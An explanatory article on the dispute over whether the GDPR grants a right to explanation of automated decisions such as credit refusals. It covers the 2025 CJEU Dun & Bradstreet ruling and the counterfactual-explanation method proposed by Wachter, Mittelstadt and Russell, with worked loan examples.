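# Counterfactual explanations and the dispute over a right to explanation in the GDPR

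## What the GDPR says about automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and it has applied in every member state since May 2018. Most of it concerns how organisations collect, store and share data, but a few provisions deal with decisions that computers make about people. Lawyers and computer scientists have argued since 2016 over whether those provisions give people a right to an explanation of such decisions. The argument led to a proposal for counterfactual explanations, which tell a person how their data would have had to differ for the model to return a different result. Under the proposal, organisations would give these explanations whether or not the law required them.

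Suppose a woman applies online for a loan. She enters her income, job and address, the lender adds a report from a credit agency, and a scoring model uses this information to estimate how likely she is to repay. The estimate falls below the lender's cut-off, and the website refuses her within seconds, without any employee looking at the file. The GDPR calls her the data subject, the person whose data is being processed. The lender is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and it owes her the duties set out in the law. The regulation's official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives nearly the same example, "automatic refusal of an online credit application".

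The lender may find it hard to tell her why the model refused her. Such a model is often called a black box because its inner workings are hidden or too complex to follow. *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (Goodman and Flaxman, 2016) lists three obstacles, taken from the researcher Jenna Burrell. Companies may deliberately conceal their methods. Most people cannot read code, so showing it to them achieves little. And a model that optimises over a very large number of variables does not work in steps that match human reasoning, so even an expert with full access cannot follow it. The seriousness of this last obstacle depends on the model. A linear model represents only simple relationships and is easy to interpret. A random forest averages over many separate predictors, and Goodman and Flaxman saw little hope of explaining the learned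 weights of a neural network with many layers.

### The binding articles

Article 22(1) gives the data subject "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing", provided that the decision has legal effects for the person or affects them to a similar degree, as the refusal of a loan plainly can. Whether the refusal is "solely" automated depends on what the lender's staff do. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi warned in *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist* (2017) that a right to explanation would cover only a narrow range of decisions, and on their reading even slight human involvement might take a decision outside the article. The member states' data protection authorities took a stricter line with controllers in draft guidelines of 2017, asking for oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision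 and ruling out a "token gesture" (quoted in Selbst and Powles, *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, 2017).

Article 22(2) makes three exceptions to this right. A controller may make a decision by machine alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the data subject, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has given explicit consent. A lender would most naturally rely on the contract or on consent, and in both cases Article 22(3) requires safeguards. The data subject must have "at least the right to obtain human intervention", to express her point of view and "to contest the decision". Article 22(3) does not mention an explanation. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards, which the GDPR does not list.

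The dispute centres on the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", which appears in Articles 13(2)(f), 14(2)(g) and 15(1)(h). These provisions cover what a controller must tell people about its use of their data. In the same wording, each requires the controller to disclose that it uses automated decision-making of the kind Article 22 covers. "At least in those cases", the controller must also provide this information about the logic and explain the significance of the processing and its "envisaged consequences" for the data subject. The GDPR does not define "meaningful information". The three provisions differ mainly in what triggers the duty to disclose and when it applies.

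| Provision | When the controller owes the information | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13(2)(f) | At the time it collects data from the data subject | When the applicant fills in the form |
| Article 14(2)(g) | Within a reasonable period after it obtains data from another source, and within a month at most; sooner if it contacts the data subject or passes the data on before then | After the credit agency's report arrives |
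| Article 15(1)(h) | When the data subject asks, with an answer due within a month, or three months for complex or numerous requests | At any time, including after the refusal |

Articles 13 and 14 require the lender to give notice unprompted, whereas Article 15 is a right of access that the applicant must invoke. The later papers disagree about whether this difference in timing affects how much the lender has to reveal. Under Article 12, the information provided under all three articles must be concise, intelligible and in plain language, and normally free of charge.

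A controller need not tell data subjects what they already know, and Article 14 also excuses it from giving notice where that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A lender is most likely to object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, since a competitor, or an applicant who wants to game the score, could use the details of its scoring model. Under Recital 63, access should not harm trade secrets or intellectual property, but a controller may not withhold all information for that reason.

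### Recital 71

The GDPR mentions an explanation of a decision only once, in Recital 71 of its preamble. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that open an EU law and give the reasons for its articles. Recital 71, which accompanies Article 22, repeats the safeguards of Article 22(3) almost word for word and adds two more. The data subject should receive specific information and be able "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

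If those words had been in Article 22 itself, the loan applicant could have demanded an explanation as of right, and there would have been little dispute. Articles bind the controller and recitals do not, although courts use recitals to interpret articles. In a 1989 judgment quoted by Wachter and colleagues, *Casa Fleischhandels*, the EU's Court of Justice said that a recital may "cast light on the interpretation to be given to a legal rule" but cannot itself be such a rule. In a 1997 judgment the Court added that anyone interpreting an act must take account of the reasons that led to its adoption. Wachter and colleagues cite one scholar, Ugo Pagallo, who holds that recitals can alter the binding rules, but the case law they collect goes against his view.

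The applicant therefore cannot rest a claim on Recital 71 alone. She can cite it to help interpret an unclear article, but Wachter and colleagues find no ambiguity in Article 22(3)'s list of minimum safeguards. Selbst and Powles give the recital more weight, as support for the rights in Articles 13 to 15 as well as Article 22.

### How the explanation came to be in a recital

The GDPR replaced the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which already dealt with automated decisions. Article 12(a) of the Directive, in the text that Better Regulation reproduces, gave people a right to "knowledge of the logic involved in any automatic processing" of their data, at least where the processing led to automated decisions. The only safeguard the Directive named against such decisions was an opportunity to express one's view. The Directive took effect through laws that each member state passed, while the GDPR,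 as a regulation, applies directly.

The European Commission's 2012 proposal for the GDPR did not include a right to an explanation. In November 2013 the European Parliament's report on the proposal added one to the binding text. Its version of Article 20, which later became Article 22, required the safeguards to include a right to "human assessment" and to "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". It also went further than the final law by covering profiling measures based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing.

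The Council, which is made up of the member states' governments, instead listed three safeguards in the article of its December 2014 text (human intervention, expressing one's view and contesting the decision) and put the explanation in Recital 58, the forerunner of Recital 71. Wachter and colleagues reconstruct these steps using the *Comparison of the Parliament and Council text*, a side-by-side printing of the two versions by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Commission, Parliament and Council then negotiated a common text, and on this point the law of 2016 followed the Council. However, the final Article 22(3) replaced the Council's "such as" with "at least", which made the three safeguards a minimum rather than examples.

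The move made the wording ambiguous. In Parliament's draft, an employee would assess the case, and the data subject would learn the reasons for the outcome of that assessment. Recital 71 kept the phrase "such assessment" but refers to human intervention instead of human assessment, so it is unclear whether the assessment is the employee's or the algorithm's. Goodman and Flaxman took it to be the algorithm's. The difference matters to the loan applicant because an explanation of the employee's assessment might tell her little about why the model scored her as it did.

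The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) objects that the package would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft compromise among the member states left that change out. The member states settled their common position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026) reports that they will next negotiate with the other EU institutions. The 2016 wording remains in force until those negotiations lead to a new law.

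### Goodman and Flaxman's claim, and the papers that followed

The paper by Goodman and Flaxman, who were both at Oxford, did much to popularize the phrase "right to explanation". They wrote it for a workshop on interpretable machine learning in the summer of 2016, soon after the GDPR's adoption, and meant it as a guide for engineers. They wrote that the new law would give users a right to ask for an explanation of algorithmic decisions about them. They thought Article 22 might prohibit many of the algorithms then in use for credit, insurance, advertising and social networks, and they welcomed the pressure this would put on researchers to build models that people can understand.

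Goodman and Flaxman devoted only a short section to the legal argument, and they changed its basis between versions. The original workshop version relied on Recital 71 and quoted its words about an explanation of the decision. A later version dropped the recital from the argument and relied instead on Articles 13 and 14, which require "meaningful information about the logic involved". Selbst and Powles, who compared the versions, presume that the reason for the change was that recitals cannot impose requirements. Articles 13 and 14 are binding, but they do not contain the word "explanation". Goodman and Flaxman did not discuss Article 15, which also requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" and which the data subject can invoke after a decision. They also made their claim more cautious, writing in the *AI Magazine* version that the law "may also effectively create" the right.

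Goodman and Flaxman were more definite about what an explanation would have to contain. At a minimum, they wrote, it should describe how the inputs relate to the predictions, so that a person could find out which features matter most, or whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan if the applicant belongs to a minority. Those questions are about the model as a whole, but in the abstract they promise an explanation of the decision about a particular user. They did not say how the two kinds of explanation fit together, and much of the later dispute is about that question.

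Newspapers, parliamentary committees and the British data protection regulator soon repeated that the GDPR would give people a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, also at Oxford, disputed this in a 2017 paper in *International Data Privacy Law*. Two papers in the fourth issue of the same volume took the other side: one by Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles, and one by Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé, who argued for what they called a right to legibility. In the subtitle of "Slave to the Algorithm?", published the same year, Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned readers that a right to an explanation was probably not the remedy they were looking for.

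In November 2017 Wachter and Mittelstadt released *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* with a new co-author, the computer scientist Chris Russell. The three repeated that the GDPR contains no legally binding right to explanation, and proposed counterfactuals as a kind of explanation that does not require setting out the model's internal logic. In March 2018 Edwards and Veale returned to the subject in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, asking in the subtitle whether the aim should be a "right to better decisions". The GDPR began to apply two months later.

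## Whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation

Wachter and colleagues accepted that the GDPR entitles people to some information about automated decisions, but denied that it entitles the loan applicant to know why she was refused. Selbst and Powles replied that the GDPR requires "meaningful information about the logic involved", and that information is not meaningful if it leaves her unable to understand what happened to her. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on that phrase and agreed with Selbst and Powles on most points.

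### The case against the right

Wachter and colleagues, who used credit scoring as their example, sorted explanations by subject and timing. An explanation of system functionality describes how a decision system works in general, for instance its criteria or decision tree. An explanation of a specific decision gives the reasons for one outcome, such as the weight each feature carried or the group the model compared the person with. A controller can offer an explanation before the decision (ex ante) or after it (ex post).

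| What the lender explains | Ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|
| System functionality | The types of data the model considers, the purpose of the score, and its effect on terms such as the interest rate | The same information |
| The specific decision | Normally impossible, since there is no decision yet | The applicant's score, the data the model considered in her case, and the weight of each item |

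They allowed one exception. If a model is simple or linear and the controller discloses it in full, a person can in principle work out her result beforehand.

In 2016, newspapers and officials were announcing a right to an ex post explanation of a specific decision. Wachter and colleagues looked for a basis for this right in Article 22, Articles 13 and 14, and Article 15. On Article 22, Parliament's draft had put the explanation in an article, but it was moved to Recital 71, which they read as a deliberate choice to make it non-binding. They also argued from the rule of law that, because regulators can fine a controller that neglects a duty, the duty must exist beyond doubt before anyone enforces it. On this view, courts may interpret the scope of a right but may not create one.

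Wachter and colleagues described a "timeline problem" with Articles 13 and 14. A lender must give notice when it collects the data, before it has made a decision, so the notice can describe only the system and not the reasons for the decision. They conceded that Article 14 weakens this argument slightly, because notice about data from a third party can come later. They also noted that both articles refer to Article 22(1) and 22(4) but not to Article 22(3), which contains the right to contest a decision, and so saw no textual link between that right and the information in the notice.

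Article 15 was harder for Wachter and colleagues, because the applicant can invoke it after the refusal. They argued that its wording still refers to the future, because the controller must disclose the "envisaged consequences" of the processing, which makes little sense for a decision already taken. The German version refers to the effects the controller intends, which suits an account of a system's purpose better than an account of one case. And if the legislators had wanted Article 15 to cover individual decisions, they could have reused the recital's words about "the decision reached". The argument is reasonable for the consequences but weaker for "the logic involved", which is a separate item in the same sentence and has no tense. Wachter and colleagues admitted that the wording alone could not settle the matter, and turned to how member states had applied the 1995 Directive.

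Their main example was Germany. German law gave people access to the "logical structure" of automated processing, as the Directive required. It also gave them a right to hear the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, which the Directive did not require. If the "logic involved" had already included the reasons, the German legislature would not have needed the second right. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice held that the credit agency SCHUFA had to reveal which data it had used, but could keep its scoring formula secret, including the weights, the statistical values and the comparison groups. French and British law likewise required controllers to name the factors in a decision, but not their exact weights.

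Wachter and colleagues reported gaps in this evidence. In the SCHUFA case, the German court found that a human had made the decision, so it never ruled on how much a controller must reveal about the logic of an automated decision. Austria's data protection commission said in one case that the logic could include the criteria and their weights, subject to a case-by-case assessment of trade secrets.

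On this reading, the loan applicant has a "right to be informed". She can learn that the lender uses automated decision-making and how the system works in general, except for details protected as trade secrets. Wachter and colleagues did not rule out that a court might later decide that nobody can contest a decision without understanding it, or that Article 15 covers specific decisions after all. They called the second possibility "plausible (but unlikely)".

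### The reply

Selbst and Powles started from Articles 13 to 15 instead of Article 22. They argued that a controller that gives someone "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision is explaining something to them, whatever the duty is called. In their view, Wachter and colleagues had refuted only a narrowed version of the right. The title of the 2017 paper denies that a right to explanation exists, although Wachter and colleagues accept in the text a limited right to an explanation of system functionality, under another name. Selbst and Powles feared that the first company to defend a case under these articles would cite the title. Their complaint about the title is fair, but Wachter and colleagues specified early in the paper that they were disputing the right asserted in Goodman and Flaxman's abstract.

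The more important part of the reply is its test for whether information is "meaningful". The information must mean something to the data subject, who presumably has no technical training, and Selbst and Powles would judge it by what it enables her to do. At a minimum, she must be able to exercise her rights under the GDPR and human rights law. The loan applicant, for example, would need to understand the refusal well enough to tell whether she has a claim for discrimination. Selbst and Powles preferred this test to one based on personal autonomy because people differ in how much explanation they need to feel in control, and concrete interests such as trade secrecy would outweigh such a vague one. They also did not want to prescribe a format, because a rule that every explanation must list the principal factors could rule out a neural network that its controller can usefully explain in some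 other way.

In reply to the historical arguments, Selbst and Powles argued that negotiators rejected many proposals for the GDPR, and may have left the explanation out of Article 22(3) because Articles 12 to 15 already dealt with information. They added that German and Austrian practice concerned a law that the GDPR had replaced, and that the Directive's phrase "knowledge of the logic involved" lacked the word "meaningful". They also found it inconsistent that Wachter and colleagues dismissed Recital 71 as non-binding but relied on Recitals 47 and 63 to protect trade secrets.

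Malgieri and Comandé's right to legibility combines transparency with comprehensibility and covers both the design of an algorithm and its use in practice.

### How far the determinism argument reaches

Selbst and Powles also challenged the distinction between system and decision on technical grounds. A trained model is generally deterministic, so until someone changes it, the same input always gives the same result. If the model is a function *f* and an applicant's data is *x*, her result is *f(x)*. The same rules and weights apply to every applicant, so anyone who knows *f* and *x* can work out her result. The applicant knows her own data or can obtain it under Article 15. With a full account of the system, she could therefore predict her result before the lender announced it, and the distinction between ex ante and ex post explanations would disappear too. Wachter and colleagues had made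 an exception for simple models, and this argument extends it to all deterministic ones.

It works if the account of *f* is complete. But Selbst and Powles said expressly that the GDPR does not require a complete account, and a partial one may not determine the result. Suppose the lender tells applicants that income raises the score, that debt lowers it, and that it refuses anyone who scores below 15. An applicant earns 30,000 euros and owes 10,000. Counting in thousands, she scores 20 and gets the loan if the model subtracts her debt from her income, but she scores 10 and is refused if it subtracts twice her debt. Both models fit what the lender told her, so she cannot work out the result, let alone the reason for it.

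Even a complete account may fail to explain the decision. An applicant with a copy of a neural network and its millions of weights could run her data through it and get the same refusal, but still not know the reason for it. Selbst and Powles acknowledged in a footnote that many machine learning systems of the time could not be explained at either level. They set this difficulty aside because they were asking whether one kind of explanation could be available without the other.

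Selbst and Powles also considered partial accounts. A bare list of the features in a model was, they wrote, "not much of an explanation". A test of how much each feature matters on average would inform a typical applicant but give an unusual one no information about her case. They argued that such an account is not meaningful to the unusual applicant and so does not satisfy the law. That may well be right, but it follows from their test for "meaningful", not from determinism. Someone who accepts a less demanding sense of the word can still distinguish between explaining a system and explaining a decision. Selbst and Powles conceded this, though they called the less demanding version an "autonomy placebo". The disagreement was therefore about the purpose of the information, which the law's text does not specify.

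### The Court's judgment of February 2025

The CJEU answered that question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The agency sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna Administrative Court, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good.

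Another Austrian court had ruled in 2019 that the agency owed CK more information, or at least better reasons for withholding it. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, although it had sent her nothing new. CK then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which consulted an expert. The expert thought she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data are given the same value. The expert also thought the agency should add a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the CJEU what Article 15(1)(h) requires.

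The CJEU sided with Selbst and Powles on explanations of specific decisions. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives the data subject "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision mechanism works and of its result. The controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The Court used Recital 71 to help interpret this binding article. Like Selbst and Powles, it compared translations of "meaningful", which variously stress usefulness, relevance, importance and intelligibility, and it treated these senses as complementary. It did not treat "envisaged consequences" as a limit on the rest of the sentence. However, the ruling concerns the right of access. The Court said that Article 15(1)(h) forms a whole with the duties in Articles 13 and 14, but did not say how a controller could explain an individual result in advance, so the timeline problem remains unresolved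 for notices under those two articles.

The Court based this reading on the right to contest. It held that the main purpose of the information is to let people express their view of an automated decision and challenge it, which they cannot fully do without first understanding the reasons for it. This is close to Selbst and Powles's test. Wachter and colleagues had found no link between the information and Article 22(3), but they had expected that a future court might use this argument, mainly as a way to read a right to explanation into Article 22(3).

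The Court did not require controllers to hand over their algorithms, and neither side had argued that they must. It held that sending CK a complex formula, or a detailed description of every step, would not satisfy the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. So the formula the Vienna expert wanted would not have been sufficient by itself. However complex its procedure, a controller must still describe it so that the person can understand which of her data it used. If the actual assessment of CK differed from the favourable score she received, Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain the difference.

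Wachter and colleagues had expected trade secrets to heavily restrict the information people could obtain. The Court kept the protection for trade secrets but made such restrictions harder to impose. A controller that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that the GDPR precludes an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The ruling supports Selbst and Powles's objection to letting secrecy automatically override access, but a controller may still win an individual case.

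Paragraph 62 of the judgment bears on counterfactual explanations. For profiling like CK's, the Court wrote, the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find that it is sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The Court worded this cautiously, leaving the finding to the national judges, mentioning this kind of information as one possibility among others, and not obliging any controller to supply it. It did not use the term "counterfactual explanation". A lender might satisfy paragraph 62 by telling an applicant how sensitive her score is to each item of data, without naming the change that would have got her the loan. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), is slightly more favourable to such information, where the wording is "could in particular be appropriate", but it carries a notice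 that it does not bind the Court.

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers on 11 March 2025, warning that a general description of credit scoring would probably not be enough and that the information must relate to the individual's own case. The authority mentioned variations in the data only as something controllers could also provide.

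### The law in late 2026

The right the Court recognised applies to solely automated decisions. The Court had already interpreted that category broadly in *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, C-634/21, 2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. It held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates how likely a person is to repay, if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a contract. Wachter and colleagues had warned that agencies might escape the rules by presenting their scores as mere preparation for someone else's decision. The Court identified the same gap in a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. It also noted that a low SCHUFA score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

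Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, adds a right against organisations that use high-risk AI systems, including most credit scoring. A person whom a decision seriously affects can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if an employee made the final decision. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide one. The 2024 text set August 2026 as its starting date, and the Council gave final approval to amendments to the Act in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026), but it has not yet changed Article 22 of the GDPR. In mid-November 2026, the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR amendments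 as planned (*Digitaler Omnibus*). Because Article 15(1)(h) refers to Article 22 for the decisions it covers, a new Article 22 could change who can claim an explanation.

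## Russell, Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal

Wachter and Mittelstadt had argued that the GDPR does not entitle the loan applicant to know why the lender refused her, but they thought the lender should tell her anyway. They and Russell proposed a way to do this in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, published in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* in 2018.

Russell, Wachter and Mittelstadt saw four barriers to a right that would force controllers to explain the inner workings of their models. They repeated two objections from the earlier paper, that no such right is legally binding and that it would cover only solely automated decisions. They added that complex models are hard to explain and that an explanation may mean little to the person who receives it. The fourth barrier was that controllers want to protect trade secrets and other people's data, and to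 stop people from gaming the system.

Russell, Wachter and Mittelstadt therefore called for "unconditional" counterfactual explanations. Controllers would give one on request for any automated decision, favourable or not, however minor its effects and even if an employee had taken part. For example, a loan applicant could ask for one after being approved, or after a loan officer looked at her score and refused her. The proposal was a recommendation to controllers and would not compel an unwilling lender to provide explanations.

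Selbst and Powles posted their reply in the same month that the proposal first appeared, and the two sides agreed on one point. Like them, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wanted explanations that help people "act rather than merely understand". But Selbst and Powles thought Articles 13 to 15 required explanations to be useful, while Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell saw usefulness as a reason to do more than the law requires. In a footnote to the 2018 version, they rejected the view that those articles require reasons for specific decisions, and referred readers to the earlier paper by Wachter and colleagues.

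### What a counterfactual explanation contains

In the paper's main example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000 a year, and that it would have offered her the loan if she had earned £45,000. In the general definition, a model returned score *p* because certain variables had the values *v₁*, *v₂* and so on, and would have returned score *p′* if those variables had instead had the values *v₁′*, *v₂′* and so on. Ideally the new values differ as little as possible from the real ones. Russell, Wachter and Mittelstadt express this idea with the philosopher David Lewis's notion of the closest possible world.

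Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell justified calling a counterfactual an explanation by adapting a condition from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. Under the adapted condition, an applicant's income explains why the lender's model rated her a bad risk if the model would not have done so had her income been higher. The explanation covers only how the rating depends on facts about her, and leaves out the weights inside the model.

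Most researchers working on explanations at the time instead built a simple approximation of the model that was accurate near one person's data. Russell, Wachter and Mittelstadt used an invented curve with a single input to show how this can mislead. They asked which input would bring the score down to −10. A straight line fitted at the starting point gave an input of −2.5, but the true score there was 91.5. The counterfactual gave an input of 2.15, where the curve does reach −10. They acknowledged that the two methods answer different questions, and that a counterfactual would not help someone who wanted to know the slope of the curve.

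### How the method finds one

The program leaves the trained model as it is and searches for the hypothetical data *x′* that minimises this sum:

λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *x* is the applicant's real data, *f* is the model that turns data into a score, and *y′* is the score she needed. The squared term measures how far *f*(*x′*) is from *y′*, and the distance function *d* measures how far *x′* is from *x*. λ sets how heavily missing the target score counts compared with changing the data. The program finds the best *x′* for one value of λ, then raises λ and searches again until *f*(*x′*) is close enough to *y′*.

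For the distance, the authors suggested this formula as a sensible first choice:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σₖ |*xₖ* − *x′ₖ*| / MADₖ

For each feature *k*, such as income or debt, the program takes the size of the change, ignoring its direction, and divides it by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD). It then adds up the results for all the features, as the sign Σ indicates. The MAD measures how much a feature typically varies among the people in the data. Suppose five people earn £20,000, £26,000, £30,000, £38,000 and £60,000. The median income is £30,000, and their distances from it are £10,000, £4,000, zero, £8,000 and £30,000. The median of those distances, £8,000, is the MAD. It would still be £8,000 if the top earner made £600,000, so a few extreme values do not distort it. Dividing by the MAD puts all features on a common scale, where a change counts for less if the feature varies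 a lot from person to person.

In an invented example, an applicant earns £30,000, and the lender would approve her if she earned £15,000 more or owed £4,000 less. The MAD is £8,000 for income and £2,000 for debt. Dividing each change by its MAD gives a distance of 1.875 for income (15,000 / 8,000) and 2.0 for debt (4,000 / 2,000). Income is closer, so the lender tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. If the incomes of the people the formula compares her with varied less and had a MAD of £6,000, the change in income would have a distance of 2.5, and the lender would tell her about her debt instead, even though her finances and the model's treatment of them were the same.

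The example also shows why the counterfactual changes few features. Suppose the model is linear, so that making half of each change together would also be enough. An extra £7,500 of income and £2,000 less debt have a combined distance of 0.9375 + 1.0 = 1.9375, which is more than the 1.875 for income alone, so the closest counterfactual changes only income. If the formula squared each change before adding them, the distance would be about 1.88 for the combination and 3.52 for income alone, and the lender would tell her to change both. With that formula and a model with dozens of features, she might receive a list of dozens of small changes.

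To see what λ does, suppose the same applicant has a score of 57 and needs 60, and that each extra £5,000 of income adds a point. When λ is 0.1, the penalty for missing the target is so small that the best solution is to change nothing. When λ is 1, the best solution is an income of about £43,440, which leaves her 0.3 points short. When λ is 100, it is about £44,980, almost exactly on target.

For a neural network, the search can get stuck at a local minimum, a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell therefore ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. Researchers were already using nearly the same search to find adversarial perturbations, slight changes to an image that make a model mislabel it. Those searches usually change many pixels a little, and the resulting images may not look like anything a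 camera could produce, so the three thought counterfactuals needed more research before anyone could rely on them to explain decisions about images.

### The law-school test

Russell, Wachter and Mittelstadt tried the method on data about law students. They trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict first-year grades from a student's race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. They scaled the predictions so that 0 was the average, then looked for changes to five students' data that would have produced a prediction of 0. The network's original predictions were slightly above average for Person 1, at 0.17, and well below average for Person 3, at −0.77.

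Some of the first results made no sense, because the data recorded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.3. Russell, Wachter and Mittelstadt then ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with race fixed at 1, and kept the closer result. The remaining problems came from the distance function, as the results for two of the students show.

| Distance function | Person 1 (grade average, LSAT, race) | Person 3 (grade average, LSAT, race) |
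|---|---|---|
| None (real data) | 3.1, 39.0, white | 3.3, 28.0, black |
| Squared changes, unscaled | 1.5, 38.4, white | 5.3, 28.9, white |
| Squared changes, scaled by each feature's spread | 3.0, 34.0, white | 3.4, 33.4, white |
| Absolute changes divided by the MAD | 3.1, 34.0, white | 3.3, 33.5, white |

Without scaling, the search relied on changing the grade average, which covers a much narrower range of numbers than the LSAT, and gave Person 3 an average of 5.3 on a scale that normally ends at 4. With the MAD formula, the search changed neither person's grade average. The network would have predicted an average result for Person 1 with an LSAT score of 34.0, and for Person 3 with a score of 33.5 and a different race. Race therefore affected the network's prediction for Person 3.

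In a second test, Russell, Wachter and Mittelstadt used a network that predicted the risk of diabetes from eight measurements, and again got statements that named only one or two of the measurements. The two tests show that a short and correct statement can be extracted from a model too complex to describe. Both tests were computational, and nobody asked the students or patients whether the statements helped them.

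### Three aims

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued that a counterfactual can help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one later. They compared each aim with what they thought the GDPR already provided.

Russell, Wachter and Mittelstadt believed that Articles 13 to 15 entitled the applicant to very little that would help her understand the decision. Article 12(7) allows controllers to use standard icons to give a "meaningful overview of the intended processing", and they thought this suggested a notice written for the general public. They also cited the data protection authorities' final guidelines of 2018, according to which Article 15 concerns the envisaged consequences of processing "rather than an explanation of a particular decision". On this reading, an if-then statement about the applicant's own income would give her more information than she could demand.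 The 2025 judgment has since given her a right to more than this, so counterfactuals now compare less favourably with what the law requires.

Russell, Wachter and Mittelstadt were inconsistent about whether a counterfactual conveys the "logic involved", as Articles 13 to 15 require. They wrote in one passage that counterfactuals do not attempt to convey this logic, but in another they recommended counterfactuals as a minimal way to inform people about it. In a 2018 Oxford Internet Institute interview, *Could Counterfactuals Explain Algorithmic Decisions Without Opening the Black Box?*, Wachter said that counterfactuals explain what happened and not why. But Russell called them "a major step forward in answering why", and doubted that anyone could do much with an account of where a model's weights came from.

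Russell, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that counterfactuals can help people contest decisions. Article 16 of the GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data, but the controller does not have to say which data influenced the decision, so a person might have to check tens of thousands of records. A loan applicant given a counterfactual about income can check the income on file first. If the lender recorded £30,000 and she earns £45,000, she has grounds for a challenge. The method treats features as independent, which suits this purpose because a clerical error in one record usually leaves the others unchanged.

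How useful an explanation is also depends on the process for contesting a decision, which the GDPR does not specify. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell described four ways that process could proceed.

| How the controller reconsiders the case | Do the Article 22 safeguards cover the new decision? |
|---|---|
| An employee decides afresh and disregards the model | No |
| An employee decides, taking account of the model's assessment, the person's objections or both | No |
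| An employee checks the data and the processing, and the model decides again | Yes |
| The model decides again without any employee | Yes |

If an employee makes a new decision from scratch, an explanation of the model's decision may interest the applicant but has no practical effect on the outcome. In the other three cases, it can help her find wrong data or a faulty inference to object to. Russell, Wachter and Mittelstadt did not conclude that the law requires an explanation before an applicant contests a decision, but the Court later disagreed with them on this point.

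Recourse is a person's ability to obtain a better decision later by changing something about their situation. Russell, Wachter and Mittelstadt found no provision for it in the GDPR. It matters most when a loan was correctly refused, so a challenge would fail. The applicant can then use a counterfactual to judge whether a pay rise would make it worth applying again, but the lender may have replaced its model by the time they reapply. Russell, Wachter and Mittelstadt suggested that a willing lender could keep the old model for people who had received an explanation from it, or promise by contract to grant the loan if the applicant met the stated terms within a certain period.

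Even if the model stayed fixed, the applicant could still be refused after changing career to earn more, because other features of her data may change too. In the Oxford Internet Institute interview, Mittelstadt described a person who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and learns that £35,000 would have been enough. A complex model might still refuse the same person on more than £40,000, for instance because of a change in tax bracket. The counterfactual does not show that every income above £35,000 would also succeed.

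### Trade secrets and adoption

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell expected controllers to object less to counterfactuals than to other explanations because counterfactuals reveal so little. The lender discloses how a few items of data affected one decision, but not its code, its weights or other people's data. Wachter and her colleagues claimed only that this makes a leak of trade secrets less likely, provided there is a reasonable limit on the number of counterfactuals a person can obtain. The limit matters because a person may be able to reconstruct the model from several counterfactuals. In the invented loan case, if the model is linear and uses only income and debt, the two statements about the applicant show that £15,000 more income has the same effect as £4,000 less debt, and from this she can work out the lender's whole boundary between approval and refusal. A model with more features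 would take more statements to reconstruct, but Wachter and her colleagues also wanted people to receive several different counterfactuals, and each additional one weakens the protection.

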